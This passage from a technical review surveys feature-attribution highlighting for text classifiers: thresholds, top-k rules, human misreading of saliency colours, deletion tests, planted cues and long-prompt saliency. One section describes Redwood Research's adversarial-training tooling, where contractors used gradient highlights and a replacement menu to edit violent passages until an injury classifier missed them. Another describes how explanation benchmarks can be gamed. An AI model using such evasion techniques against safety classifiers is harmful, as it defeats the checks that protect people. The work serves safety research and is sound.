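A fixed cut-off of 0.1 appears in the literature, but it is easy to misapply. In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) tested attribution methods against tokens that were certain to matter. They called a token "clearly relevant" if removing it changed the prediction by more than a threshold. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) give this threshold as 0.1 and describe it as a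 cut-off for attribution scores, but Camburu and colleagues applied it to a measured change in the output. Camburu and colleagues also point out that a token below the threshold may still be essential in combination with others.

The web tool in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) uses a heatmap to show which prompt tokens influenced a language model's generated text. A second model describes the heatmap in words, and a program checks the description against fixed cut-offs. A claim that a token was significant passes if the token's peak score is above 0.16 or its average score is above 0.08, and a claim of a high average needs 0.12. In an example about the capital of France, the tokens that passed included a full stop, "The" and "of". The check confirms only that these scores were high, but most readers would take "significant" to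 mean more than that.

**Fixed numbers.** Values of k vary widely:

- *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* used 1 and 2, because its authors had planted one or two cue words in the data.
- Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, used 6, according to Kamp and colleagues. Their explanations listed features of payment transactions for fraud analysts, so the number has no particular relevance to words.
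- Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (2022) used 11, a quarter of the average text length in their data, again according to Kamp and colleagues.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) matched K, the number of tokens to highlight, to the average number of words marked in training annotations. This gave 3 for film-review sentences (SST-2), 15 for ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) and 9 for hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain). People annotated the posts, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, annotated the other two training sets. For each text, the procedure ranks the tokens by score, drops those with negative scores and marks the top K, with ties going to the earlier token. If the text has fewer than K tokens, it marks them all.

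K = 15 worked badly on CoLA. Twelve attribution methods found 88% to 100% of the words that human annotators had marked in the test sentences, but only about a fifth of their highlights were correct. These figures imply that the annotators marked at most about three words per sentence, and that the methods highlighted nearly every word. Their F1 scores, which combine the two percentages, ranged from 0.32 to 0.36, about the same as highlighting every word would have scored. Mihaila reports an F1 score of 0.387 for random marking, higher than all twelve methods. Random marking should score lower when so few words are correct, so the baseline may be based on a different count.

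Mihaila's own method, a small network trained on annotations, had an F1 of 0.47 on CoLA with a cut-off of 0.5. Some of the gradient-based methods ranked the words slightly better on a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, so much of their disadvantage in F1 came from the choice of K.

Kamp and colleagues cite earlier work that highlights a fixed 10% of the tokens, on the assumption that the number of important words grows with the length of the text. This is plausible for a film review that praises many things, but less so for a long comment with a single insult, where most of the highlights would fall on unimportant words.

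**Dataset quantiles.** Arora and colleagues highlight the tokens that drive a group of neurons, so that another language model can describe what the group responds to. Their cut-off is the highest percentile from a list that still leaves at least k different pieces of text highlighted. They compared this rule with a cut-off at the k-th highest score in the dataset, for k from 1 to 16. The percentile rule with k = 1 produced the best descriptions, judged by how well a model could predict the scores from them. This result may not carry over to explaining a classifier's label to a person.

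A dataset-wide ranking can also favour rare phrases. When Rodriguez Perez averaged scores over all occurrences of each six-token phrase, the ten highest and ten lowest averages all belonged to phrases that occurred only once. Averages over few occurrences vary more, so some of them will be extreme by chance.

### How length and method change the result

If scores sum to 1, the average score in a 20-token text is 0.05, and a cut-off of 0.1 is twice the average. In a 200-token text the average is 0.005, and the same cut-off is twenty times the average. No text can have more than nine tokens above 0.1, and a long review with thirty moderately important words could have no highlights.

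A fixed k highlights a much larger share of a short text than of a long one. In the dataset that Kamp and colleagues used, texts ranged from 5 to 113 tokens, so k = 4 would highlight 80% of the shortest text and less than 4% of the longest.

The attribution method matters as much as the length. This table shows the scores for "not good film" as shares of their total, with the words that different rules would highlight:

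| Method | not | good | film | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.4 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | all three | none | any two |
| Gradient times input | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | not, good | not | not, good |
| Best-swap HotFlip | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | not, good | not | not, good |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 0 | not | not | not, and either other word |

The gradient norm gives all three words the same score, so a threshold of 0.3 makes every word look important and a threshold of 0.4 makes none look important. At 0.3, integrated gradients highlight one word fewer than gradient times input and best-swap HotFlip, but at 0.4 all three methods highlight only "not". Differences between the methods' highlights therefore depend partly on the threshold.

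### Kamp and colleagues' peak rule

In 2023, Kamp and colleagues set out to measure this effect on real data and find a rule that adapts to each text. They used e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Human annotators had highlighted the words that justified the label, four per pair on average. Kamp and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with ten random seeds and kept the model whose attributions differed least from those of the other nine.

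The comparison covered six methods: LIME, Partition SHAP (a variant of SHAP), the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and integrated gradients multiplied by the input. Plain integrated gradients here omits the final multiplication, so its scores do not add up to the change in output.

Their measure, agreement at k, works as follows:

1. Take the k top-scoring tokens from each method.
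2. For each token, compute the share of methods that selected it.
3. Average these shares over all tokens that at least one method selected.

If two methods each select k tokens and share c of them, their agreement is k/(2k − c). This is 1 if they select the same tokens and 0.5 if they share none. Agreement tends to rise with k and must reach 1 when k equals the length of the text.

With a fixed k, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most with each other, especially when k was small. The pairs that included gradient times input or plain integrated gradients agreed least. LIME and Partition SHAP also agreed more with the human annotators than the gradient-based methods did.

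The peak rule highlights a token if its score is higher than both neighbours' scores and the average for the text. It selected an average of 4.5 tokens per text for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for plain integrated gradients. The table shows how much the rule raised agreement with other methods compared with a fixed k. The agreement scores are sums over method pairs, so the gain for a typical pair is smaller.

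| Fixed k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Plain integrated gradients | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

There was no gain above k = 5. The gains at small k are hard to interpret because the peak rule selected more tokens than the fixed rule, and agreement tends to rise with the number of tokens.

The 2024 follow-up tested for this by shuffling each method's scores within the text and applying the peak rule to the shuffled scores. A useful rule should produce more agreement between two methods' original scores than between one method's original and shuffled scores.

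| Method | Tokens selected | Agreement with own shuffled scores | Agreement with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.56–0.78 |
| LIME | 5.3 | 0.57 | 0.57–0.78 |
| Gradient | 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Gradient times input | 6.8 | 0.59 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Integrated gradients, plain | 7.3 | 0.60 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 5.7 | 0.58 | 0.58–0.64 |

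Plain integrated gradients agreed less with every other method than with a shuffled copy of its own scores, and gradient times input did little better. These were the two methods that the peak rule had seemed to help.

Negative scores were part of the cause, because they pull the average down and let weak peaks exceed it. Averaging only the positive scores works better. When Kamp and colleagues did this, both methods dropped to about 3.5 tokens per text, and all six methods passed the shuffling test.

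Peaks also arise by chance. If scores are in random order, a token has a one-in-three chance of scoring higher than both neighbours, so a text of 24 tokens, the average length in the follow-up, has about eight peaks without any signal. With the loosest averages-based threshold in the follow-up, the six methods had between 7.4 and 8.5 peaks. The choice of words to highlight therefore depends mostly on the requirement to exceed the average.

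Another limitation of the peak rule for sentiment is that it can never highlight two adjacent words. In "not good film", it could mark "not" or "good" but not both. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that the rule favours isolated words, while people tend to think in phrases.

### What a threshold hides

Highlighting reduces each word's score to a yes or no, so a cut-off of 0.1 colours a word that scores 0.101 but not one that scores 0.099. Ties can be even more misleading. Suppose all three words in "not good film" have the same gradient norm. With k = 2 and ties going to the earlier token, "not" and "good" are highlighted only because they come first, even though the result looks like a sensible explanation.

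If software ranks words by absolute score and highlights them in a single colour, a reader also can't tell whether a word supported or opposed the label.

A rule that always highlights at least one word hides cases where no word has a strong signal. In the example classifier, the text "film film film" has z = 0, and gradient times input is 0 for every word, but a rule with k = 1 would still highlight the first "film". Mihaila's method uses a cut-off of 0.5 and marks the highest-scoring token if none passes, on the assumption that every prediction has some supporting evidence. When the two classes have nearly equal probabilities, highlighting nothing might be more accurate.

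Shading each word according to its score and providing the raw scores on request would avoid most of these problems, though readers focus on a few words anyway.

### Setting a threshold by comparison

Most of the thresholds above are conventions. Comparing attribution scores with scores that contain no information about the decision gives a better reason for choosing a threshold.

A program could choose which words to highlight by adapting the test in *XU-RS*, which sets the embedding of the top-ranked token to zero, measures the change in the output, and subtracts the average change for 20 randomly chosen tokens. A stricter rule would highlight a word only if removing it has a larger effect than all 20 random removals. A word no different from the others would pass about one time in 21. That is acceptable for one word chosen in advance, but if the program tested every word in a 200-token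 text, about ten would pass by chance. The rule also compares words only with each other, so a word can pass even when every effect in the text is tiny.

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) masks the top-scoring k% of tokens and checks whether this harms the model more than masking according to random scores. A developer could use the same comparison to choose what share of tokens to highlight, increasing k until masking the additional tokens does no more harm than masking random ones.

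An untrained model is another possible reference. *More Than Words* (2021) keeps a classifier's encoder, replaces the weights of its other layers with random ones, and measures how many of the top-scoring tokens stay the same. If each model's top five tokens have three in common, the overlap is three out of seven different tokens, or 0.43. To turn this into a threshold, one could score the text with several such models and highlight only words whose share of the total score is higher in the trained classifier than in any of them. This would filter out words that score highly because of their position or the size of their embedding. The score of a word that passes depends on training, but the classifier may still not rely on that word.

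*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) treats interpreting a score as a hypothesis test, which can find an effect that isn't there (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). Raising the threshold for highlighting a word reduces false positives but increases false negatives. No threshold rule alone can distinguish a true cause from noise, because both can have the same score, so measuring the error rates requires cases where the cause is known.

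*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gave film reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, so that only the articles predicted the label. The trained model was over 97% accurate. When attention weights were used to score the words, the articles received 8.6% of the attention and made up 7.9% of the words. The average article therefore scored only about 9% more than the average word, so a cut-off low enough to include most of the articles would probably also highlight much of the rest of the review.

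## How people read and use highlighted words

People need different things from highlighted words depending on how they use them. Someone trying to fool a classifier can change a highlighted word and see whether the score moves, so a bad highlight only wastes time. Someone checking a single decision usually has no such test and has to trust the highlight. A researcher describing what a classifier has learned from thousands of texts can tolerate errors in individual texts, as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction.

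### Finding inputs that break a classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a tool for fooling a classifier. The classifier reads three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and should reject the fourth if it introduces an injury (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). Injuries stood in for catastrophic mistakes that a future AI system must never make, so the team wanted to find even rare failures and train the classifier on them.

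Contractors looked for these failures by editing. They started with a passage that contained an injury and tried to bring the classifier's injury score below 5% while keeping the injury in the text. The interface gave them two kinds of help:

- It highlighted in yellow the tokens with the largest gradient norm.
- Clicking on a token opened a menu of replacements. A language model suggested words that would fit, and the menu sorted them by how much each one lowered the score.

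The gradient therefore only suggested where to edit. The order of the menu came from measured substitution scores, not from HotFlip estimates.

In one session, the passage was about a man who had expected to search "over a hundred bodies". Suggested replacements, such as "rifle" for "binoculars", and a few manual edits lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.066 in fifteen minutes. The edited passage still mentioned the bodies, but the man now expected to "go ravage like a hundred lifeless bodies".

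A small experiment measured how long contractors took to find one successful example, with and without the tools. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on such examples | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After training on such examples | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tools cut the time by 35% for the first classifier and 41% for the second. Contractors also found the work much more frustrating without them.

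In an earlier version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues reported a tenfold speed-up for the replacement menu, based on an informal test with one contractor. The final version includes the experiment described above instead.

Neither test measured how much the yellow highlights helped, and the team later wrote that it had not analysed the tools separately. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the highlights "sort of a rough guide" to which words to consider replacing. Most of the benefit probably came from the menu, since it offered specific words and showed which ones lowered the score. Giving some contractors the same menu with randomly placed highlights would have shown how much the real highlights helped.

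The Redwood team also wrote later that the tone of its first blog post about the project had been too positive, mainly about the classifier, which still missed some blatant injuries after the extra training. The team remained fairly confident in the tools and guessed that they help even more with finding blatant failures. Contractors mostly found borderline cases, but a researcher using the tool took about an hour to find a sentence that the classifier missed, in which a character's heart explodes.

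Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, ran a controlled test of explanations in a similar task. Crowdworkers edited hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident in its original label, which was either "genuine" or "fake". With a BERT classifier, popular methods for explaining individual predictions helped no more than having no explanation. The workers did better when they saw the word weights of a simple linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT.

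One likely reason is that such weights apply to every review, while people can learn little from the highlights on one review about which words would matter in the next. The experiment tested how well people could edit new reviews after a training phase, but Redwood's contractors saw the highlights while editing, so the highlights may still have saved them some time.

### Checking a single decision

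In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlights help people make better decisions. They showed 271 crowdworkers a news summary and three articles, and asked which article the summary described. Each article came with a language model's score for its similarity to the summary.

Everyone answered 16 questions, with up to three minutes for each. Twelve were hard because the articles covered the same topic and differed only in small details. In only a third of these was the article with the highest score the right one.

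The control group saw only the scores, and each of the other four groups also saw one type of highlight. The table shows accuracy on hard questions for the control group and three of the others.

| Highlights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| Words that raised or lowered the similarity score (SHAP) | 35.2% |
| Key sentences chosen by a summarisation model | 36.7% |
| Sentences closest in meaning to the summary | 58.6% |

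The fourth type of highlight, which marked sentences that shared wording with the summary, also improved accuracy significantly. Participants with SHAP highlights scored barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. They answered faster than the control group, so they may have relied on the highlights instead of reading closely.

SHAP highlights show what influenced the similarity score, but on most hard questions the wrong article scored higher. In a question about a volcano in Chile, only the right article mentioned rising river levels, and SHAP did not highlight that passage clearly. Even a perfectly faithful explanation could have misled people, because the details that affect the score may not be the ones that identify the right article.

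Answering a hard question correctly usually meant overruling the model, so the experiment also tested whether people could catch its errors. The SHAP highlights made them worse at this. No threshold was applied to the SHAP scores, and participants in that group complained most about too many highlights, so a sparser version might have done less harm.

Most participants in every group that saw highlights called them helpful, even in the groups whose accuracy fell. Favourable user feedback is therefore weak evidence that highlights improve decisions.

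Earlier experiments that Kim and colleagues review were also discouraging. Only some explanation methods helped people judge more accurately whether hotel reviews were fake. In sentiment classification and question answering, when the model was wrong, people did worse with explanations than without them. Studies with fraud analysts gave conflicting results.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) also studies fake reviews, with 166 participants. Each participant saw word highlights from relevance propagation in one condition and explanations written by a language model in the other. Because both conditions included an explanation, the study can't show whether highlights are better than no explanation.

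### How readers misjudge the colours

Even accurate scores can mislead if people misread the colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people sentences with words shaded in red. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

In the first two studies the shades were random, so a tendency to rate long words higher, for example, had to come from the readers. The third study used integrated gradients. The table shows which factors significantly affected the ratings after accounting for each word's shade.

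| | English reviews, random shades | German fact-checking, random shades | English reviews, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 25 | 60 |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| How many sentences the person had already rated | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the word's shade in its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Sentiment of the word | yes | not tested | no |
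| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes |

Only the distortion from word length appeared in all three studies. The third study had about 3,000 ratings with ordinary shading, compared with 7,500 in the first, so it may have missed some weaker effects.

In the first study, the shade of the highlighting affected ratings far more than anything else. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that ratings rose because longer words have a larger coloured area. If "joyless" and "bad" had the same score, readers would probably think "joyless" mattered more.

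Words with strong sentiment also got higher ratings than their shade alone would explain. Participants seem to have confused what influenced the model with what would have influenced them. One participant rated a red full stop only 3, unsure why a full stop would be important. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for shortcuts in a classifier, because readers may discount the highlights that reveal something unexpected.

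Some of these distortions are avoidable. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the shades to compensate for predicted misreadings reduced the drift in ratings over a session.

A word's neighbours also affect how people read its colour. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used the same rating question in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. They analysed responses from 64 participants who saw random shades and 36 who saw SHAP scores.

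When words were shaded at random, a word's importance rating moved towards the shade of the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase. For example, a dark "New" could make a paler "York" seem more important. If the neighbouring words were unrelated, the rating moved away from the neighbour's shade, so a dark neighbour made the word seem less important.

In "not good film", gradient times input gives "good" half the score of "not". Readers who see "not good" as a phrase might therefore overestimate the importance of "good".

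With SHAP scores, neighbours again affected the ratings, but within phrases the effect now came from the word on the right, and it moved ratings closer in some cases and further away in others. The evidence that neighbours matter is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular correction. Jacovi and colleagues also found that word length again affected ratings in both experiments, but they found no effect of sentence position when the shades were random.

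In all five experiments, participants reported what they thought influenced the model's output. None of the experiments tested whether these misreadings lead to worse decisions. The effects may be too small to matter when one word is much darker than the rest, but they may be more important when several words have similar shades.

### Describing what a classifier has learned

Highlights can also help researchers study a large collection of texts. In *Learning from Machines*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2022) trained BERT classifiers to identify which US presidential campaign had placed a Facebook advertisement, using advertisements from 2017 to 2020. He then used integrated gradients to find the language that set the campaigns apart.

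The comparison of Donald Trump and Joe Biden checked that the method gave sensible results. Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren were harder to tell apart, but the scores still showed differences in wording. Sanders's advertisements used "campaign" and "donate", while Warren's used "grassroots movement" and "chip in". The word rankings correlated fairly weakly with those from established methods, although the top words suggested similar themes.

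Jacobs-Harukawa recommends reading highlighted advertisements in full instead of relying only on ranked word lists, because isolated words can be ambiguous. For instance, it is hard to guess that Republicans used "mother" more in a congressional debate on abortion. Researchers can keep the reading manageable by highlighting a random sample of advertisements.

Random errors matter less in this use than in checking a single decision, because they tend to cancel out over thousands of advertisements. But a systematic error, such as overrating full stops, will persist throughout the collection. Researchers who read highlighted texts one at a time are also exposed to the distortions described above, which they can largely avoid by using a ranked list of scores.

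A classifier can also miss real differences between the campaigns. If "chip in" already identifies most of Warren's advertisements, subtler features of her style would do little to improve the classifier's predictions, so it may not learn them in training. A phrase without a highlight may therefore still be typical of a campaign.

Two checks can separate claims about the campaigns from claims about the classifier. Counting how often each campaign uses "chip in" shows whether the phrase is more common in Warren's advertisements. Replacing it with "donate" and rerunning the classifier shows whether the prediction depends on it.

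## Testing whether the scores match what the classifier uses

An attribution method's scores can't be checked against a correct list of the words a real classifier relied on, because nobody has such a list. Human annotations can't replace it, because they record the words people would have used. Even full knowledge of a classifier doesn't always give a word a single correct score. Every number in the example classifier is known, yet "good" in "not good film" correctly gets −2 as an effect and 0 as a share.

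Researchers therefore test the scores indirectly, and the tests often disagree about which method is best.

### Deletion tests

If the highlighted words matter, the prediction should change when they are missing and survive when only they remain. DeYoung and colleagues turned this idea into two standard measures in 2020, for a benchmark called ERASER:

comprehensiveness = p(text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

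sufficiency = p(text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Here p is the probability of the predicted label. Good highlights should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For "not good film", the example classifier's probability of "negative" is 0.88, and different highlights give these results:

| Highlighted | p without them | Comprehensiveness | p with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
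| not | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| good | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| film | 0.88 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| not, good | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0 |

Highlighting "not" alone gives better comprehensiveness than highlighting "not" and "good" together, but worse sufficiency. Highlighting both words halves the comprehensiveness, because deleting "not" leaves a positive text while deleting both leaves a neutral one. Highlighting only "film" gives the same sufficiency as highlighting only "not", since either word alone gives a probability of 0.5. Both measures depend on how many words are highlighted, so researchers often average each measure over several highlight sizes.

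These tests favour methods built on deletion. When only one word is highlighted, its comprehensiveness equals its leave-one-out score, provided both use the probability and remove words in the same way, so no other method can beat leave-one-out. When several words are highlighted, leave-one-out scores are a less reliable guide to comprehensiveness because the words may duplicate each other. LIME and SHAP still have an advantage over the gradient norm because they also delete words, whereas the gradient norm measures the response to tiny changes. A good result is useful to someone who wants to know what deletion would do, but it is weaker evidence that the scores describe the classifier's reasoning more broadly.

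Another version of the test counts how often removing the top-ranked token changes the predicted label. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) report that the label changed 11.7% of the time on average with the best standard attention-based score they tried, and 14.0% after they modified the classifiers. Several words support many of these predictions, so a low rate doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

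Some researchers have compared classifiers with such tests, on the theory that higher results mean a more interpretable classifier. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) argue against this in *Robust Infidelity*. They masked each text's words in order of their integrated gradients until the label changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average share of words masked. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa detected toxicity about equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but BERT's fidelity was 30.4% and RoBERTa's was 11.8%. The label never changed for 9% of the texts with BERT and 86% with RoBERTa.

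About 91% of those comments were inoffensive, and deleting words from an inoffensive comment will rarely make it toxic. RoBERTa's low score may therefore reflect sensible behaviour.

These tests can also count a text as a complete failure when the ranking seems reasonable, because the label never changes. In a film-review example, the classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking the three top-ranked words, "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", lowered this to 71.7%, but masking "The" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8%. Crothers and colleagues still consider such tests useful for comparing explanations of the same classifier, though heavily masked texts are out of distribution in those comparisons too.

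Results can also improve without the explanations getting better. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly improved a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency results without changing its predictions or explanations for ordinary test texts. They exploited the tendency of full texts, highlighted words and leftover words to look different from one another. A model trained to keep its label for highlighted words and change it for leftovers would do very well on both measures, even with poor highlights.

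Hsia and colleagues also inflated the results of EVAL-X, an alternative meant to resist such exploits, by using explanations that encode the label. For example, an explanation method could highlight the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. The position of the highlight would then perfectly reveal the label without showing which words the classifier used.

### Planted cues

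Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a classifier to depend on words they chose themselves. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* describes the most careful test of this kind for text classifiers. It uses three types of cue, built from artificial tokens that don't occur in the original data:

- **Single token:** "#0" means that the label is 0, and "#1" means that it is 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
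- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token cues imitate natural shortcuts such as "3 out of 10", where "3" alone means little and the order matters. The test has five steps:

1. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert a cue at random positions and set the label to match the cue. Add these texts to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
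2. For the two-token cues, also insert single special tokens into some of the original texts without changing their labels, so that one token alone predicts nothing.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Run both on new texts that all contain a cue.
5. Compute attribution scores for the classifier trained on the mixed data, and count how many of the top-scoring tokens belong to the cue.

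The fourth step checks that the classifier uses the cue. Classifiers trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on these texts, while those trained on the original data were right half the time, as expected from guessing. The classifiers trained on the mixed data had therefore learned the cue, and nothing else in the texts helped predict the label. Learning the cue lowered accuracy on the original test data by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three cue types.

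The table shows precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue. Only the top token counts for single-token cues, and the top two count for the others. Each cell gives results for film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments, in that order. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time.

| Classifier and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
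|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients from mask tokens | 0.71 / 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.56 |
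| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.88 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.66 |

For BERT, the gradient norm found nearly every cue, while gradient times input missed most of them. For the LSTM, gradient times input was usually better. The gradient norm typically ranked one of the LSTM's two cue tokens near the top and the other much lower. In comments with a token-in-context cue, a reader would have to go down an average of 26 tokens in the ranking to find both.

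A method that worked on a simple cue could also still fail on a harder one. Gradient times input had perfect precision for the LSTM on single tokens, but its precision fell to 0.35 on full reviews with a token-in-context cue.

Results also depended on the baseline used for integrated gradients. Switching it from mask tokens to padding for BERT lowered precision on ordered pairs in film-review sentences from 0.71 to 0.14. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients did exactly as badly as gradient times input in all nine tests.

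The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because its residual connections carry information past each layer unchanged. In the example classifier, every token has the same gradient, so the gradient norm could never find a planted cue. The gradient norm's success with BERT therefore depends as much on BERT as on the method.

The results come from a single training run per setting and cover only two-class tasks. The cues are also unusually easy to find because they completely determine the label, which natural shortcuts usually don't. Their tokens are new to the vocabulary, so the classifier learns their embeddings only from the task and may respond to them unusually. I would give more weight to the failures than to the successes, because a method that misses "#0" when that token alone decides the label is unlikely to find a subtler shortcut.

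### Texts with nothing to find

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) instead trained classifiers on texts that contain no useful cues. Each text had 20 tokens and a random label. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third shuffled a set of different punctuation marks. The researchers trained BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent relative, with ten random seeds each. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance.

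When there is nothing to learn, the top-scoring token should be equally likely to appear in any of the 20 positions. The table shows how far each method departed from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. Each cell lists the values for the three datasets in the order above.

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.39 / 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.24 / 0.66 / 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 / 0.37 / 0.30 | 0.11 / 0.36 / 0.05 |
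| Integrated gradients, plain | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.16 / 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.15 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.03 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 / 0.26 / 0.23 | 0.22 / 0.26 / 0.10 |

The gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six cases. For ModernBERT on the sequences of full stops and commas, the gradient strongly favoured the start of the text. Plain integrated gradients spread the scores more evenly over the positions but gave full stops higher scores than commas. ModernBERT had weaker position biases than BERT on average, but stronger biases towards particular tokens. A statistical test ruled out random noise as the explanation for the differences between seeds.

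The scores may still be faithful despite these preferences, because even a classifier that has learned nothing useful computes an output, and that output may be more sensitive to the first token. But the methods showed different preferences for the same classifiers, so the classifier can't be the only source. Whether a preference comes from the classifier or the method, a highlight on the first word or a full stop may have nothing to do with the task.

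Deletion tests didn't reveal that the gradient had the strongest position preference with BERT. On the shuffled punctuation marks, comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for every method, because removing one token hardly affects a classifier that is already guessing.

Kamp and colleagues also tested classifiers that had learned almost perfectly to detect causal statements. Each text contained three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, which were presented in all six orders. Without a position preference, the top-scoring token should fall in each sentence position a third of the time. BERT's explanations slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the departure from an even spread was 0.11 with Partition SHAP and 0.01 with LIME. Position preferences can therefore persist even when a classifier works well, but their size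 depends on the attribution method.

### Long inputs

A small preference for irrelevant tokens can add up in a long text. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on language models that generate text. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated passage and asked for the password. After confirming that the model answered correctly, they computed how much each prompt token contributed to the answer.

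The instructions, the hidden sentence and the question should receive nearly all of the score. The table shows the percentage they received with Mistral-7B at different prompt lengths, measured in tokens.

| Method | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 13.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
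| TokenSHAP | 15.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| Attention bias optimisation | 45.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values, and AT2 uses a linear model. The last row is Zhang and colleagues' own method, which adds an adjustable bias to the attention each token receives and searches for the biases that make the answer most likely. Even this method gave more than half of the score to irrelevant text at 1,000 tokens and about 85% at 10,000.

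In a map of the AT2 scores, much of the misplaced score fell on common function words and punctuation. Kamp and colleagues found similar preferences in much smaller models.

The decline with length exaggerates the problem, because the test measures shares of a total and longer prompts contain more irrelevant tokens. The average relevant token had a gradient norm about 1.5 times that of the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and about 1.6 times at 10,000. For AT2, the ratio rose from 3.3 to 8.2. The methods therefore didn't become worse at distinguishing relevant tokens from irrelevant ones in this model, but the thousands of small scores on irrelevant tokens added up to more than the few larger scores on relevant ones.

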